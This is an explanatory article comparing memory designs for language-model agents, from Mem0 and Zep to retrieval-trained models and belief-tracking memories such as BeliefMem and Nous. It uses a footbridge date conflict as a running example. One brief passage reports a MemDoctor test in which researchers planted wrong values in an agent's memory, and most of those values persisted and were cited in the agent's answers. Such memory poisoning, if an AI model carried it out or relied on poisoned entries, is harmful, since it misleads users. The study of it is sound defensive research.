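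In MemGPT, the model moves text between its context window and a larger store, much as an operating system swaps data between memory and disk. Zhu and Wu, whose product competes with MemGPT, describe the stored entries as unstructured text that piles up as a raw log. Both dates would stay in the log, but nothing would connect them, and the generator might load only one.

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) have a language model resolve the conflict when it writes to the store. After each exchange, the model receives the new messages, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the new ones, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, a program finds the ten most similar entries in the store. The model then adds the fact as a new entry, updates an old entry, deletes an old entry that the fact contradicts, or does nothing. If the model follows these instructions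 in June, it deletes the March entry, which is the only record that a more reliable source gave 2011. If the assistant had read the two pages in the opposite order, it would have deleted the blog's date instead. A second version of Mem0 stores facts as a graph and marks contradicted ones as invalid instead of removing them.

Zep's engine, Graphiti, also stores facts as links in a graph. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Graphiti keeps two timelines for these facts, one for when a fact was true in the world and one for when the system recorded it. A contradicted link gets an end date but stays in the graph. Zep also connects each link to the conversation or document it came from.

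This works very well for something like a person's address, where the old value was true until the new one replaced it. But the year the bridge opened doesn't change, so one of the sources, the one giving 2011 or the one giving 2013, is wrong. If the newer entry invalidates the older one, the graph preserves the history but still chooses between them by order of arrival.

Such bookkeeping can use many tokens. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used over 600,000 tokens to take in one conversation from LoCoMo, a memory test whose conversations average about 26,000 tokens. They call the measurement independent, but it comes from the developers of Mem0, a competitor of Zep.

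According to Liang and colleagues, A-MEM links new notes to related old ones and rewrites the old notes' descriptions as new material arrives. The two notes about the bridge would probably end up linked, making the generator more likely to receive both. But the link would show only that the notes are related, not which one is right. Rewriting also has a drawback, because an old note's description may come to reflect text that arrived months after its source.

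Newer designs mostly preserve old entries. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several. APEX-MEM only adds entries and resolves changes when a question arrives. TOKI keeps overridden facts in an audit record. CUPMem searches for other entries that a change might affect, so it could catch an instruction to book Maria's trains from Leeds after she has moved to Manchester. *SodaMem* (2026) requires supporting source text for every lasting claim and labels each claim as active, superseded or invalid.

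A label like "active" records whether an entry is current, but not how likely it is to be true. SodaMem's record format has fields for times, sources and the people or things involved, but none for a probability. *Time and Space* (2026) mentions an exception, a graph memory that tracks confidence. But these memories generally give a program entries and dates without credences, and no way to tell a date that one blog mentioned once from a date that twenty independent sources confirmed.

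### A memory with sources and a confidence value

Zhu and Wu designed Agent Zero Memory to fill some of these gaps. It turns conversations, files and connected accounts such as email into three separate memories: a timeline of events, a graph that links people and projects to those events, and a set of curated notes. Every entry includes its origin, the time the system created it and a pointer to the original text. New events are added to the timeline without replacing old ones, so the system would keep both dates for the bridge, each with its source.

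A small classifier first decides whether a question needs memory. If it does, a language model searches each of the three memories separately. It can filter by date or speaker, run further searches, and open the original text. For each memory, it returns an answer, citations and a confidence between 0 and 1. A final step merges the answers and citations and combines the three confidences into one.

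The confidence therefore starts with the language model's own searches. The paper calls the final step aggregation and gives no formula for it. It doesn't mention counting independent sources or weighting them by reliability, so there is no reason to expect the 0.86 from the footbridge example. It lists as future work both making a stated 0.9 mean "right 90% of the time" and finding a principled way to choose between conflicting versions of a fact. One of the design's principles requires every stored item to carry a confidence, but the formal definition of an item includes only its origin, time and pointer. The confidence that the paper describes in detail belongs to an answer and is produced only after someone asks a question.

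Agent Zero Memory must decline to answer unless it has opened every entry it cites and a cited entry supports each claim in the answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that this design makes fabrication structurally impossible. This is true of invented citations, since a program can check that the system opened each entry it cites. But whether an entry supports a claim is a matter of judgment, which a language model can get wrong. Even a perfect judge of support would accept the answer "2013" with a citation to the blog.

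On LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions about long conversation histories, the system answered 95.6% correctly, compared with 94.87% for its strongest rival. The difference is about four questions in a single run, and the rival's score comes from a different test set-up. None of the published results measure how good the confidence values are.

### Tools and the decision to search

Calculators, databases and search engines return a value, usually without any indication of how reliable it is. The generator decides whether to call a tool, what to send it and whether to rely on the result. If it takes 2013 from the blog and uses a calculator to find the bridge's age in 2026, it gets 13. The subtraction is correct, but the age will be wrong if the blog's date is wrong.

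A log of such calls doesn't by itself provide the reasons for a belief. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from output that merely influenced it. A false entry in memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In the example, a log could show that the blog's page was in the context when the generator wrote "2013", but not whether the page was a good enough reason to write it.

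Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that the effect of tools on confidence depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three settings: without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. They then averaged its stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, where lower confidence is better.

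| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because an interpreter gives definite feedback while search results are noisy. A crash clearly shows that something is wrong with a program, but a search for the bridge returns a page about the bridge whether or not the date on it is correct. Still, even the lowest figure in the table is far too high for answers that were all wrong, and the comparison covers only one small model.

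The researchers also trained search agents to state better confidence. One possible reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence q. But with this reward, a right answer with q = 0 earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with q = 0, so the model may have little reason to prefer being right. They used this reward instead:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
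wrong answer: −β₂q²

Both β₁ and β₂ are positive, so a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. Training with rewards for both accuracy and confidence cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with standard training, and accuracy stayed competitive with this version. The better-calibrated confidence estimate still exists only when the model generates it.

Confidence also matters before a search, because many systems search only when the generator's confidence is low. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold assumes a well-calibrated generator. If the system searches only when confidence is below 80%, and the generator learned 2013 from its training data and gives it 95% confidence, the system won't retrieve either page or detect the disagreement.

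Searching every time isn't a good solution either. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them classed as unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the models correctly declined 54.7% of the time without search and 47.7% with it.

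Much of this drop comes from Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The increase in token use was more consistent across models. Xie and colleagues counted each input token as a quarter of a token and each search as 500 tokens. By this measure, average token use per correct response doubled, from 382 to 765. When they raised the limit on searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones.

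Models declined to answer more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. A page that discussed the disagreement about the bridge might also help, but neither the council's page nor the blog mentions the date given by the other.

### Fresh text, sources and quick edits

These designs are good at supplying information that the generator lacks. In tests by Xuan and colleagues, the small model answered 15.5% of the Natural Questions correctly by itself, 34.3% when a prompt let it search, and 43.1% after training to search. Liang and colleagues write that external storage lets a system update its knowledge and trace an answer to its source with little computation. The assistant can give the bridge's opening date the same day the council posts it online, with a link that the user can check.

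With a store, the generator also doesn't have to reread everything. Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than putting the entire conversation into the context window. A store can also be kept when the generator is replaced. When Zhu and Wu ran the same memory with eight different language models, accuracy on LongMemEval stayed between 92.2% and 95.6%, though the cheapest model cost about a thirtieth as much per question as the most expensive.

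If the blogger changes 2013 to 2011, the assistant can find the new date as soon as the program indexes the page again, with no retraining. But any notes the assistant wrote from the old page will still contain 2013. If the system stored a pointer from each note to its source, it can find those notes and recheck them. If it kept only the text, it has to search for them and may miss some.

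## Language models that keep facts outside their weights

If a generator learned the wrong opening date for the footbridge during training, that date stays in its weights even after someone corrects every web page and stored note. Some researchers have therefore changed the training. One approach hides facts from the generator while it learns, so that it has to look them up. Another trains a second network to hold the knowledge.

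### The nearest-neighbour language model

Both approaches owe something to the nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes an ordinary language model and adds a datastore with one entry for every token in a collection of text. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, describe the procedure. For each position in the text, a program runs the model on the preceding words and saves the resulting vector as a key k_i. It saves the token that came next as the value v_i. Later, when the model is writing, the program computes the vector k for the current context, finds the nearest keys, and lets each of them vote for its token:

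p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ_i 1[v_i = y] · exp(−d(k, k_i)/τ)

Here 1[v_i = y] is 1 if the neighbour's token is y and 0 otherwise, d is the distance between two vectors, and τ controls how quickly a vote shrinks with distance. The program scales the votes to add up to 1 and mixes them with the model's own prediction:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

One example is a sentence about the launch of the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The ordinary model gave "1906" a probability of 1.57%, and the neighbours gave it 40.62%. With λ = 0.25, the setting Cao and colleagues used in their tests, the mixed probability is about 11%.

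The datastore takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, even when the smallest GPT-2 model supplies the vectors. In a test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the search made generation 2.17 times slower. The design also adds knowledge without removing any from the weights. Since p_LM comes from a model trained in the ordinary way, deleting a datastore entry removes that entry's contribution to predictions but leaves the weights unchanged.

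### Leaving facts out of the training loss

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) try to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They define a fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769).

The first step is to mark the facts in the training text. GPT-4o did this for a small sample of documents. The researchers discarded the marks that fitted their context worst and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest. That model then marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens, which produced a database of 54.6 million triples.

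Next, a program inserts a database lookup into the text just before each value. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on", followed by a query containing "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", the value the database returns, and the date from the original sentence.

The last step changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = −Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

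m_t is 0 for the tokens of the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. Training therefore never rewards the network for predicting the date inside the lookup. It does reward the network for writing the date in the sentence that follows, but the date is then in the context a few tokens back, so the network only has to copy it.

When the trained model writes a query, a program compares it with the rows of the database and returns the value of the most similar row, so a query for "Birthday" can find "Birth Date". If no row reaches a similarity of 0.6, the program returns "unknown".

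Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text. A checking program could support 31.9% of the claims in biographies generated by the largest model, compared with 14.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Accuracy rose from 22.7% to 50.8% on PopQA questions about rarely visited Wikipedia topics, and from 52.0% to 58.1% on T-REx, where the model completes factual sentences. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%, 29.2% and 60.5% on the same three tests, so the claim that the small model matches its factual precision is roughly right. But the checking program could not support about two thirds of the claims in the small model's biographies. The lookups also multiplied training time by 1.8 and the time per generated token by 2.2.

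### Forgetting by deletion

When facts are stored in database rows, a person can make the system forget something by deleting rows. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to use lookups, put the authors' details in the database, and then deleted the entries behind 5% of the questions. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen those entries. A statistical test compares it with a model trained without them, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test detected no significant difference between the two.

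Deletion reached a p-value of 0.31, and the model scored 0.55 on a combined measure of how well it still handled everything else. An ordinary fine-tuned model scores 0.60 on that measure before anyone tries to make it forget. NPO, a leading method that trains the weights away from unwanted answers, reached a p-value of 0.14 but lowered the combined score to 0.45. A variant called SimNPO kept the score at 0.58 but had a p-value of practically zero, so it had not forgotten properly. (The combined scores are only roughly comparable, because part of the measure depends on the probability of answers that the lookup model writes in a different format.)

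Invented authors are a favourable case because none of their details appear in the text that Llama learned from, and the researchers assumed that the database covered all of them. A real person who asks a company to delete their data may appear in thousands of documents, including sentences where the marking program missed the fact. Similarity search can also return the wrong fact. After someone deletes the row with Napoleon's birth date, the most similar remaining row might be another person's birth date. If its similarity is above 0.6, the generator receives that date instead of "unknown".

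Zhao and colleagues also tested edits, using questions that require several facts in sequence. They fine-tuned the 382-million-parameter model to answer by a chain of lookups and then gave it a database with changed facts. It answered 69.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for the best rival method, which used a model with 7 billion parameters. The result is an upper bound because the researchers used the benchmark's own clean database instead of one extracted from text. Chained lookups have an advantage over a file of notes, where changing Maria's office left the instruction to book her trains from Leeds. If the generator looks up the office each time it needs a departure city, only the office has to be changed.

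### Queries that are vectors

Many facts don't fit into a triple. For example, the reason a council closed a footbridge may take a whole clause to state. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the triples with pieces of free-form text. When the model needs a fact, it produces a single special marker instead of writing a query, and a program uses the network's last-layer vector at that marker as the query. The program finds the stored key closest to the vector and inserts the matching text, and the model continues writing.

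To make such vectors useful for searching, the researchers paired each marked fact in the training text with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?". Let f be the network's vector at the marker and q its vector for the matching question. Training reduces

−log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σ_k exp(f·q_k/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the same training batch. The term is small when f is much closer to its own question than to the others. The researchers average it with a mirror-image term that compares each question with all the facts, and add a quarter of the result to the usual loss, which again leaves out the facts themselves.

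This model was compared with an improved version of the earlier design, using the same 360-million-parameter architecture and the same Wikipedia text. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 46.5% on PopQA and from 5.6% to 21.2% on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. Both models scored 47.4% on T-REx. The table shows models of the same size trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, with some Wikipedia added towards the end. The store contains about 240 million pieces of text from Wikipedia.

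| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with four retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

Feldman and colleagues point out that their model's 21.7% on SimpleQA is about the same as GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But their model had a store to consult, while the other scores came from a public leaderboard for a benchmark meant to measure knowledge held in a model's weights. A fairer comparison is with ordinary retrieval, in the second row of the table, which does better on two of the tests and worse on the other two.

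The model nearly always used the text it received. It got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. The search returned the wrong text in 32 of these cases, the model never searched for the right information in 12, and it had the answer but failed to use it in only one. Some questions were ambiguous. At least five books are called *Rage*, for example, and when asked for the author, the model retrieved and wrote "Bob Woodward", who wrote one of them, but the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

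Vector queries make the system harder to inspect. Logs of the earlier design include the query itself, such as a request for Napoleon's birth date, but Co-LMLM's logs show only the retrieved text. However, a version that used queries written in words performed much worse. It answered only 15.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly and took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query, instead of 2.2.

The keys in the store are also vectors produced by one particular network. A developer who replaces the generator can keep the pieces of text but has to recompute all the keys. Feldman and colleagues describe adapting the index after fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

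### A second network as memory

Other researchers train a separate network to imitate nearest-neighbour voting, so the finished system doesn't need the datastore. MLP Memory (Wei et al., 2025) uses a network of simple layers for this, and Memory Decoder uses a small transformer.

To train a Memory Decoder, Cao and colleagues first build a datastore from a collection of specialist text. For each position in that text, they search for the nearest neighbours, leave out the entry for the position itself, and save the votes. The memory then learns from the loss

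L = β·KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − β)·(−log p_mem(next token))

KL measures how far the memory's prediction is from the neighbours' votes and is 0 when they are identical. The other term is the usual loss for the token that actually came next. Cao and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the two terms count equally. After training, they discard the datastore and run the memory alongside the generator on the same text:

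p = α·p_mem + (1 − α)·p_LM

This is the nearest-neighbour formula with a network in place of the search. It made generation 1.28 times slower than the generator alone.

The same memory can serve several generators if they share a vocabulary. Cao and colleagues trained memories with 0.5 billion parameters on clinical notes, financial news and refugee decisions, and attached them to Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Averaged over the three fields, the memories lowered perplexity from 14.30 to 4.06 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 5.85 to 3.46 for the largest.

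In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, also from July, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained memories with up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of general text. Attaching the largest memory to Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, raised the model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34. Pythia-12B, which has many more parameters than the small model and its memory combined, scored 37.24.

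Wei and colleagues conclude that enlarging the memory is more efficient than enlarging the generator. But they initialized this memory from Pythia-6.9B, a complete language model that scores 36.30 by itself, so the memory and generator together score only about one point higher than Pythia-6.9B alone. Tests in specialist fields give better evidence that the imitation helps. The researchers compared a memory with an ordinarily trained model of the same size, attaching each to the same generator. Both were trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters scored 23.21 on a biology benchmark with the memory and 13.00 with the ordinary model. On a law benchmark the difference was much smaller, 30.78 to 29.10.

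This kind of memory is also a set of weights. A developer can swap the law memory for the finance memory in one step, but can't directly change a single fact, such as the footbridge's date. They would have to correct the text, recompute the votes and retrain the memory, or edit its weights with the same unreliable techniques used on other networks. Deleting personal data could be harder than before. Wei and colleagues gave the biology memory the start of 1,024 passages from its training text. It reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model with ordinary training. When they removed a four-word phrase, the memory supplied it exactly in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model. They present this as better traceability to the training data, but it is a drawback for someone who wants a record removed.

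### What remains in the generator

Researchers can test how many facts a generator still holds by switching off its store. In the table above, this lowers Co-LMLM's accuracy on PopQA from 50.6% to 17.3%. Feldman and colleagues take drops like this as evidence that the knowledge has moved out of the weights. The drop shows that the model relies on its store, but comparing it with the ordinary model is a better test of what its weights contain. The ordinary model scores only 18.9% on PopQA, which covers rare topics, and a small model's weights hold few facts about these however it was trained. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, Co-LMLM without its store scores 9.2%, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%. This is stronger evidence that its weights absorbed fewer facts.

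Zhao and colleagues' models kept more. With the database off, they completed 32.0% to 38.5% of the T-REx sentences correctly, which is 74% to 81% of what the ordinary models managed. Some of these answers must be guesses from context. For example, one test sentence gives a man's name and birth year and says that he is an Indian, and the expected next word is "actor", which a model could produce without knowing anything about him. Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence from the invented authors, whose details are harder to guess. The network quickly learned to predict those details during ordinary fine-tuning, but stayed bad at it when they were left out of the loss. So the method seems to work for the facts that the marking program catches. Everything else, including general knowledge that doesn't reduce to a short answer, still goes into the weights.

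It is less clear whether a network can learn to reason without learning facts. Zhao and colleagues ran five tests of common sense and simple science. Their largest model averaged 37.8% and the ordinary one 37.7%, but guessing gives 30.7%, so the ordinary model had little ability to lose. Co-LMLM provides a somewhat better test because its scores were higher. After training on web text, it averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%, though the versions trained only on Wikipedia scored 40.6% and 41.8% respectively. These results don't show what would happen in a model large enough to solve difficult problems.

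It may not be possible to separate facts cleanly from a model's other abilities. Before a model can look up Napoleon's birth date, its weights must already encode that Napoleon was a person and that people have birth dates. Attaching a separate memory to Pythia-1.4B raised the model's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, from 56.12 to 59.43, so the memory seems to hold more than facts.

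### Moving a fact does not record its certainty

All these designs change where the system keeps its knowledge, but that change alone doesn't record how sure the system should be. If the training text includes the blog that dates the footbridge to 2013, the database gets a row giving the bridge's opening year as 2013. Like entries in most agent memories, the row has no credence. Co-LMLM links each entry to its source document, so a program could discover that the date came from a blog, but the generator receives only the date.

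Training also teaches the generator to copy the values it looks up. In each of millions of training examples, the value comes from the sentence the model is about to complete, so it is always right apart from marking errors. Copying makes the output follow the store, which is useful when the store is correct, but the model will state an uncertain date as confidently as a well-established one.

A missing row is more informative, because it can show that the system doesn't know something. Current models make little use of this. When Co-LMLM finds nothing with a similarity of at least 0.7, it answers from its weights. Feldman and colleagues chose this so that the model could answer questions the store doesn't cover, but the reader can't see that the lookup failed. Zhao and colleagues' program inserts "unknown" when a lookup fails, but they never trained the model to respond to it. A lookup can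 also fail because of a poor query rather than a gap in the database. When Zhao and colleagues checked 50 T-REx lookups by hand, 10% failed because the database had no entry, and another 18% because the unfinished sentence didn't provide enough context for a good query.

The votes in a nearest-neighbour model resemble credences more closely because they are probabilities, but they measure how often a word followed similar passages, not how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose three blogs copied the date 2013 from one another, only the council gives 2011, and all four passages are equally close to the current context. Then 2013 gets 75%. Because the votes are scaled to sum to 1, they also don't show how good the matches are. Adding the same amount to every neighbour's distance shrinks all the votes by the same factor before scaling, so p_kNN stays the same even if none of the passages is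 about the bridge any longer.

A network that imitates the votes loses still more of this information. Wei and colleagues found that the biology memory chose the same most likely token as the neighbours in 86.6% of cases, and that its remaining errors came mainly from cases where the votes were spread over many tokens. In the Dreadnought sentence, the neighbours gave "1906" a probability of 40.62%, while Cao and colleagues' memory gave it 98.65%. The date is right, but the higher probability doesn't come from any additional evidence about the ship.

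## Memories that store probabilities

Few of the stores described so far hold a number that a program could read as the system's confidence in a fact, and a language model usually chose the numbers that do exist. In several designs from 2026, a language model still reads the incoming text and decides what it supports, but a fixed formula updates the stored number, so anyone can check or repeat the calculation.

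### Self-reinforcing error

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent that calls an online service, API X, several times and gets no answer within the time limit. The agent writes "API X failed" in its memory, which leaves out the possibility that the service may have been only limiting requests per minute. In later sessions the agent reads the note and avoids the service, so it never finds out that the service is working again. Liao and colleagues call this *self-reinforcing error*. Replacing the note with "API X is operational" doesn't help for long, because the agent reverses it after the next timeout.

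Other experiments suggest that stored conclusions can do this kind of harm. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had agents learn from records of their own earlier attempts over ten rounds of tasks. In one comparison, all the agents could draw general lessons from these records before a task, but some deleted the lessons afterwards and others stored them for reuse. Deleting worked better in all four settings. With the model Llama-4-Scout, agents completed 54.7% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, when they deleted their lessons and 26.7% when they kept them. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues think a wrong lesson can shape the agent's next attempts, and a new lesson drawn from those attempts can then repeat the mistake. They found associations that fit this explanation but don't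 claim to have shown the cause.

Wrong entries also tend to remain in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a test in which 80% of the wrong values that researchers planted in an agent's memory were still there at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related fault, in which agents that repeatedly rewrite their own memory can carry a false claim from one version to the next.

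### How BeliefMem updates a conclusion

BeliefMem, the design by Liao and colleagues, can store several candidate conclusions about the same attribute. For the status of API X, it might hold both "permanently down" and "temporarily limiting requests", each with its own number p. When a new observation supports a candidate, a language model estimates how strong the support is, as a number Δ between 0 and 1, and a program computes

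p_new = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

This is the *noisy-OR* rule. It treats each observation as an independent chance of establishing the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if all the chances fail. A candidate at 0.7 that gets support of strength 0.5 rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and a second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.925. The cap at 0.99 prevents any conclusion from becoming certain.

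When the agent needs the information, a program looks for attributes that match the current situation, favouring those that changed recently. It then gives the generator up to four candidates for each attribute, with their numbers. An agent that sees "permanently down, 0.85" next to "temporarily limiting requests, 0.7" has a reason to try the service again.

Those two numbers add up to 1.55, although the two conclusions can't both be true. Liao and colleagues allow this so that a well-supported conclusion doesn't lose value when the list of candidates gets longer. They also say that the stored values are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. A planning program can therefore use them to rank the candidates, but it can't treat 0.85 as the chance that the service is down.

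The noisy-OR formula can only raise a conclusion's number. A separate rule lowers it to 0.25 when an observation supports a different conclusion about the same attribute, whether the old conclusion rested on one observation or twenty. No entry falls below 0.25 and any support raises an entry, so the most recently supported conclusion always has the highest number. In its ranking, BeliefMem therefore behaves like a memory that keeps only the newest value, except that the older candidates stay visible.

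The published prompt for processing conversations also does less than the API example suggests. It calls for 14 to 20 separate facts that the conversation supports, each with a confidence, but not for other possible explanations. If the language model extracts only "API X failed" from a timeout, the memory has no alternative explanation to store.

### What the BeliefMem tests measured

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo's questions about long conversations and on ALFWorld. They scored LoCoMo answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, BeliefMem averaged 42.4. Mem0 averaged 35.2 when they ran it and 41.0 according to its developers.

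On ALFWorld, agents completed 59.9% of the tasks with a BeliefMem memory built from 1,500 example runs, 54.0% with the best rival memory and 22.4% with no memory. With 2,000 runs, BeliefMem's figure was 53.3%, slightly below the rival's, and with 3,000 it was 58.7%. These results are weak evidence that BeliefMem is a better method, because its lead depends on the number of runs used and the test has 274 tasks.

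The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time.

| Version of BeliefMem | LoCoMo, F1 | ALFWorld, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| Candidates shown without their numbers | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| No updating of existing entries | 20.4 | 40.8% |
| Only the likeliest conclusion kept | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| No new entries | 14.5 | 22.6% |

On ALFWorld, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the other candidates, and showing the probabilities adds another eight points. On LoCoMo the probabilities matter more. But the version of BeliefMem that keeps only the most likely conclusion does worse than ordinary memories that also keep one conclusion, such as Mem0, which scored 35.2 on LoCoMo and completed 39.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. Removing the candidates must therefore damage something else in BeliefMem, so the table overstates how much the uncertainty itself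 contributes.

Neither benchmark tests self-reinforcing error. For ALFWorld, the researchers built the memory from recordings of expert runs before testing began, so the agent's choices did not affect its contents. In a further experiment, they selected 102 badly wrong entries and updated each ten times with a random mixture of true and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that stores single conclusions. However, the researchers supplied these observations, whereas the agent in the API example never gets any because it has stopped calling the service.

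### Nous and Bayes' rule

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studies a memory called Nous, which stores a probability distribution for each attribute of each entity. For a person's employer, it might hold 0.87 for one company, 0.08 for another and 0.05 for "unknown". A language model extracts the entity, the attribute and the value from each message, and a program then applies Bayes' rule. If a report with reliability r names the value v, and there are n possible values, then

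p_new(v) ∝ r · p(v)

p_new(u) ∝ (1 − r)/(n − 1) · p(u) for every other value u

The program scales the results to add up to 1, so one employer can gain only if others lose.

Suppose the employer is either A or B, with even odds at the start. One report with a reliability of 0.95 names A, and three reports with a reliability of 0.55 name B. The odds in favour of A are then

(0.95/0.05) × (0.45/0.55)³ ≈ 10.4

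which makes the probability of A about 0.91. One good source outweighs three that are barely better than guessing. If every report has a reliability of 0.7 instead, the odds are (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7)³ = 9/49, and the probability of A falls to about 0.16. When all the reliabilities are equal, all that matters is how many more reports name one employer than the other, so the rule only counts reports.

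BeliefMem would reverse the ranking and put B above A, even with the original figures. Suppose its language model rated the strength of the evidence at 0.95 for A and 0.55 for each report of B. BeliefMem keeps the numbers of new entries between 0.7 and 0.9, so A would start at 0.9 and B at 0.7. The first report of B would also cut A to 0.25, and the next two would raise B to 0.94.

Nous also has a rule for information that gets old. If no new report arrives for a time t, the distribution moves towards equal probabilities:

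p_t(v) = λ^t · p_0(v) + (1 − λ^t)/n

With λ = 0.99 per day, the probability stored for a person's employer falls from 0.91 to about 0.80 after thirty days without news. This decay makes sense for jobs because people leave them, but the year a footbridge opened doesn't change, so each attribute needs its own λ. Nous allows this, but none of Singh's LoCoMo tests triggered the decay, so they provide no evidence on whether decay helps.

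For every update, Nous saves the old distribution, the new one, the time and the text that caused the change. Someone who disagrees with a credence can find the message that led to it in this log.

### When the arithmetic makes a difference

Singh's main finding is that Bayes' rule often adds nothing. On three LoCoMo conversations with 385 questions, Singh replaced it with a rule that puts all the probability on the newest value. The answers averaged 69.6 with Bayes' rule and 72.5 with the replacement when a language model graded them, and 36.8 and 36.3 when measured by shared words. Nous also keeps a list of every value that has ever come up for an attribute, which mattered more. Without it, the grade fell to 66.6. A question about what someone has painted over the years needs the whole list, because the most probable painting alone can't answer it.

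The result has two causes. LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory statements of different quality, so the newest value is usually the right one. Nous also gave every report the same reliability, which reduces Bayes' rule to counting, as in the example with 0.7. Singh checked this in a simulation without a language model. With one fixed reliability, Bayes' rule found the current value 67.1% of the time, compared with 73.5% for keeping the newest. With reliabilities that matched the sources' true reliability, it found the current value 100% of the time, compared with 74.3% for keeping the newest.

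The finding also makes it less likely that BeliefMem did well on LoCoMo because it weighs conflicting evidence. Both sets of experiments are easier to explain if the main benefit comes from keeping old values visible to the generator. If so, BeliefMem's numbers may help mainly by showing which value is current, since the newest value always has the highest number.

To test Nous on contradictions, Singh wrote 60 short scenarios in which people make statements, some of them false, about an attribute. The question is always what the attribute's current value is. A language model estimated each statement's reliability from how confidently the speaker worded it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

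| Kind of scenario | Nous | Newest statement | Most frequent value | Language model reading all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value stays the same among false reports | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Value clearly changes | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Value changed recently | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Confident statements are false | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

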